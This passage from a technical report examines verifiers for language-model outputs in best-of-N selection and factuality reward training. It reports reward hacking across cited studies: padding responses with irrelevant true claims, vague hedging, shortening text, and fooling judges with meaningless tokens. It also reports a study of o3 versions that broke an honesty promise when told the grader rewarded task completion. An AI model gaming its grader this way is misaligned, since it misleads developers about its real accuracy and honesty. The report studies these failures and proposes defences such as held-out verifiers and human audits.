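Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. Their verifiers were the short test suites of two benchmarks, and they used much longer suites to check which programs really worked. When they applied a penalty for wrong programs that passed, the best number of tries was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. Many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many tries they had.

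The rate b depends on the model generating the outputs as well as on the verifier. Iyengar measured it for 17 models on one of the same benchmarks, and it rose from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. *Variation in Verification* (2025) also reports that verifiers catch fewer errors as generators get stronger. Stroebl and colleagues found more false positives from weaker models because they measured something different, the share of passing programs that are wrong. A weak model writes so many wrong programs that they can make up a large share of those that pass, even when b is small. Assuming all correct programs pass, about 12% of passing programs are wrong if a model is right 10% of the time and b is 1.5%, compared with about 3% if it is right 90% of the time and b is 31%.

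For verifiers that give scores, setting a separate threshold for each generator may be enough to stop them from accepting more of a larger model's wrong answers. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When he set the threshold for each Llama model to accept 90% of its right answers, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would give.

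### Taking the highest score

A system can also write N answers and submit the one with the highest score. As N grows, the submitted answer comes from an ever smaller group at the top of the score range. Iyengar proves that accuracy converges to the share of correct answers in that group, which can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers.

The table shows an invented verifier for which it is lower. The generator is again right 60% of the time.

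| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.98 | 2% | 3% | 40% |
| 0.5 to 0.98 | 43% | 7% | 86% |
| Below 0.5 | 15% | 30% | 33% |

If scores within a band carry no further information, choosing the highest-scoring of 4 answers gives 75% accuracy. Choosing from 16 gives 60%, no better than a single answer, and choosing from 64 gives 42%, because at least one answer almost always scores in the top band. Resampling until an answer scores above 0.5 would give 82%, however many tries it took.

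This fault would barely change the result of an ordinary calibration test. The top band contains 5% of answers, so even a gap of 0.59 between its scores and its accuracy adds only 0.03 to the expected calibration error. Vera's calibration error of up to 3% on benchmarks therefore doesn't show that its highest scores are reliable.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in real systems. When N is large, the candidates include answers unlike those the scorer was trained on, and some of them score highly for irrelevant reasons. The paper proposes a form of pessimism that gives less weight to high scores on such unfamiliar answers.

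The decline does not always occur. Iyengar tested the combined score of many verifiers on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 answers was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for resampling with language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the highest-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call. The only safe way to choose between the two methods, and to decide how many answers to sample, is to test them on labelled examples from the intended task.

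### Combining weak verifiers

If two verifiers make independent errors, requiring both to accept an answer makes the accepted answers more likely to be right. In the resampling example, the odds that an answer is right start at 1.5 to 1, and each acceptance multiplies them by a/b, or 3.6. The probability that the answer is right is then 84% after one acceptance and 95% after two. If the second verifier always repeats the first one's verdict, the probability stays at 84% after both accept.

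Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, produced the combined score that Iyengar tested. Their method, Weaver, treats each verifier's verdict as a noisy sign of whether the answer is right and estimates how much to trust each verifier. To limit the number of quantities to estimate, their basic model assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent given whether the answer is right. *FUSE* (2026) combines verifiers without labelled data.

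It is a strong assumption that language models make errors independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The effective number of independent votes is then 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

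Adding judges can even make results worse, because a majority vote raises the limit on resampling only if it improves a/b, the ratio of the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that moving from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges in the pool. On GPQA, the judges shared fewer mistakes, and nine calls raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points. Adding a different kind of verifier, such as one that reads evidence, is therefore more promising than adding another similar model, though it too needs testing for shared errors.

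### Factuality verifiers as rewards

Reinforcement learning also favors outputs that the verifier scores highly, using the score as the reward over thousands of training steps. The main published experiments with factuality rewards use evidence-based verifiers.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with VeriScore, which splits a response into claims and checks each against web search results. They sped it up from about two minutes per response to under five seconds, and built a reward from three parts:

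reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the response is better than the original model's, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims, and F is the number of those claims that the evidence supports. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality, as judged by a language model. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's response over the original model's.

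| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision wrote the least useful responses, because it padded them with true but less relevant statements. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Padding raises precision because precision is the fraction of claims that are true. A response with six true claims and four false ones has a precision of 60%, and adding ten true but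 irrelevant claims raises it to 80% without correcting anything. The relevance term removed most of this incentive and lowered precision by less than two points.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) changed the reward instead. A response earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise, so padding a response that contains an error does not raise its reward. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong claims in long responses and the share of wrong answers to short questions. AlpacaEval gives the model general instructions and measures how often a judge prefers its responses.

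| Reward | Hallucination rate, long responses | Hallucination rate, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The model trained on VeriScore wrote vaguer text, with general statements that are hard to get wrong. The all-or-nothing model mostly left out what it was unsure of. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). On PopQA, it declined 55% of questions. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of the total, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. Chen, Asai and colleagues mention no relevance term in their VeriScore reward, so the comparison does not establish that the all-or-nothing reward is better than the full three-part version.

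A model can also exploit an all-or-nothing reward by writing shorter responses. If each claim is right 95% of the time, a response with 30 claims is free of errors 21% of the time, and one with 10 claims is free of errors 60% of the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues got short, uninformative responses when they used a weak penalty for drifting from the original model. Tripling the penalty prevented this. They also stopped training if performance on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

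Other projects add separate terms to the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a score for general quality, a format check and a length penalty. *Features as Rewards* (2026) computes its reward with probes on the model's own activations, which cost less to run than the grader they are trained to imitate. One probe scores corrections of a false claim and another scores retractions.

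These gains may be hard to reproduce. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods, including the three-part reward but not the all-or-nothing one. They could not fully reproduce any of them, and on a common benchmark none clearly beat the untrained model. One method, whose reward favours short answers, had the highest precision on biographies because its biographies were about one sentence long, with 0.4 supported claims on average.

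Their result for the three-part reward is only weak evidence against it, because they trained for a tenth of the published number of steps and updated only a small add-on to the model. They also found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long responses, but training did not clearly cause them. Removing such claims from biographies lowered precision by 7 points for the original model and by 4 points for the model trained on the three-part reward.

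Even an accurate verifier gives a bad reward if it measures the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on lists of criteria. Strong judges that applied the criteria correctly scored the trained model's responses above the original model's, but the same class of judges preferred the original model's responses when comparing overall quality without the list. The criteria had left out qualities such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. Vera would have this problem in an extreme form because it scores a statement without the question, so "Water is wet" should earn nearly the full reward as an answer to any question.

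### Which errors training finds

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that when a verifier's errors are random, training improves the generator if a − b is positive, and a small difference mostly slows training. Vera's rates on the ChatGPT test give a difference of 0.67, which looks comfortably above zero.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, and according to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), neither a − b nor the overall error rate predicts their effect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model ended up solving 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a fine-tuned verifier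 that did well on a fixed test set failed during training because the generator learned to earn the reward with a single "{" or a long run of meaningless text.

Vera may generally give higher scores to statements that begin with "It is possible", as its mistakes about eclipses and triangles suggest. A generator trained on those scores could learn to start every sentence that way, which would make its text vaguer without making it more accurate.

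Training can also teach a model to consider what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

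A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On a set of coding tests, sensitivity to the grader also rose during training, though not equally on all of them. This run trained general capabilities, not factuality, so it is only indirect evidence about factuality rewards. It suggests that a generator could learn to write what it expects a checker to accept, and good scores from that checker would not show whether it had done so.

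### Precautions

The first precaution is to keep a second verifier out of selection and training, and to compare its scores with the first verifier's as training proceeds. *From Accuracy to Robustness* did this by having GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training prompts at each saved version of the model. A growing gap between the two scores is a warning that the model may be learning to fool the first verifier. The second verifier should work differently from the first, for example by reading evidence if the first does not. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used separate models for training and final evaluation, but both checked claims against web searches in the same way, so some errors could have passed both. Gupta and Joshi describe generators that learned to fool the held-out judge as well.

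People therefore need to read some of the accepted outputs. A random sample of 200 estimates an accuracy near 84% to within about five points. A system that submits the highest-scoring answer needs a separate sample from the top of the score range. Two readers per claim are better than one, since Amatya and colleagues' two annotators agreed on only 78% of 300 claims. The readers have to repeat the audit whenever the generator changes, because b changes with it.

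Length alone is a poor measure of lost content. The shorter biographies, for example, had almost as many correct claims. A developer should also count correct claims and refusals, and have judges compare responses with the original model's for relevance and specific detail. A rising share of sentences that begin with "It is possible" or state the obvious is an early sign of vagueness.

Mistakes found in these checks should go back into the verifier's training data. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason for collecting these mistakes from the live system. They study verifiers that check reasoning step by step while the generator reacts to their verdicts. One wrong rejection can push the generator towards a kind of error that almost never appears in data collected in advance. They prove that a verifier trained on the cases its own decisions lead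 to can accept far fewer wrong steps than one trained on the same amount of data collected in advance.

Retraining a judge reduces false acceptances but does not eliminate them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers fine-tuned a judge on the meaningless tokens that had fooled it. Over ten training runs, its average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42. A new search then found other tokens that the retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time.
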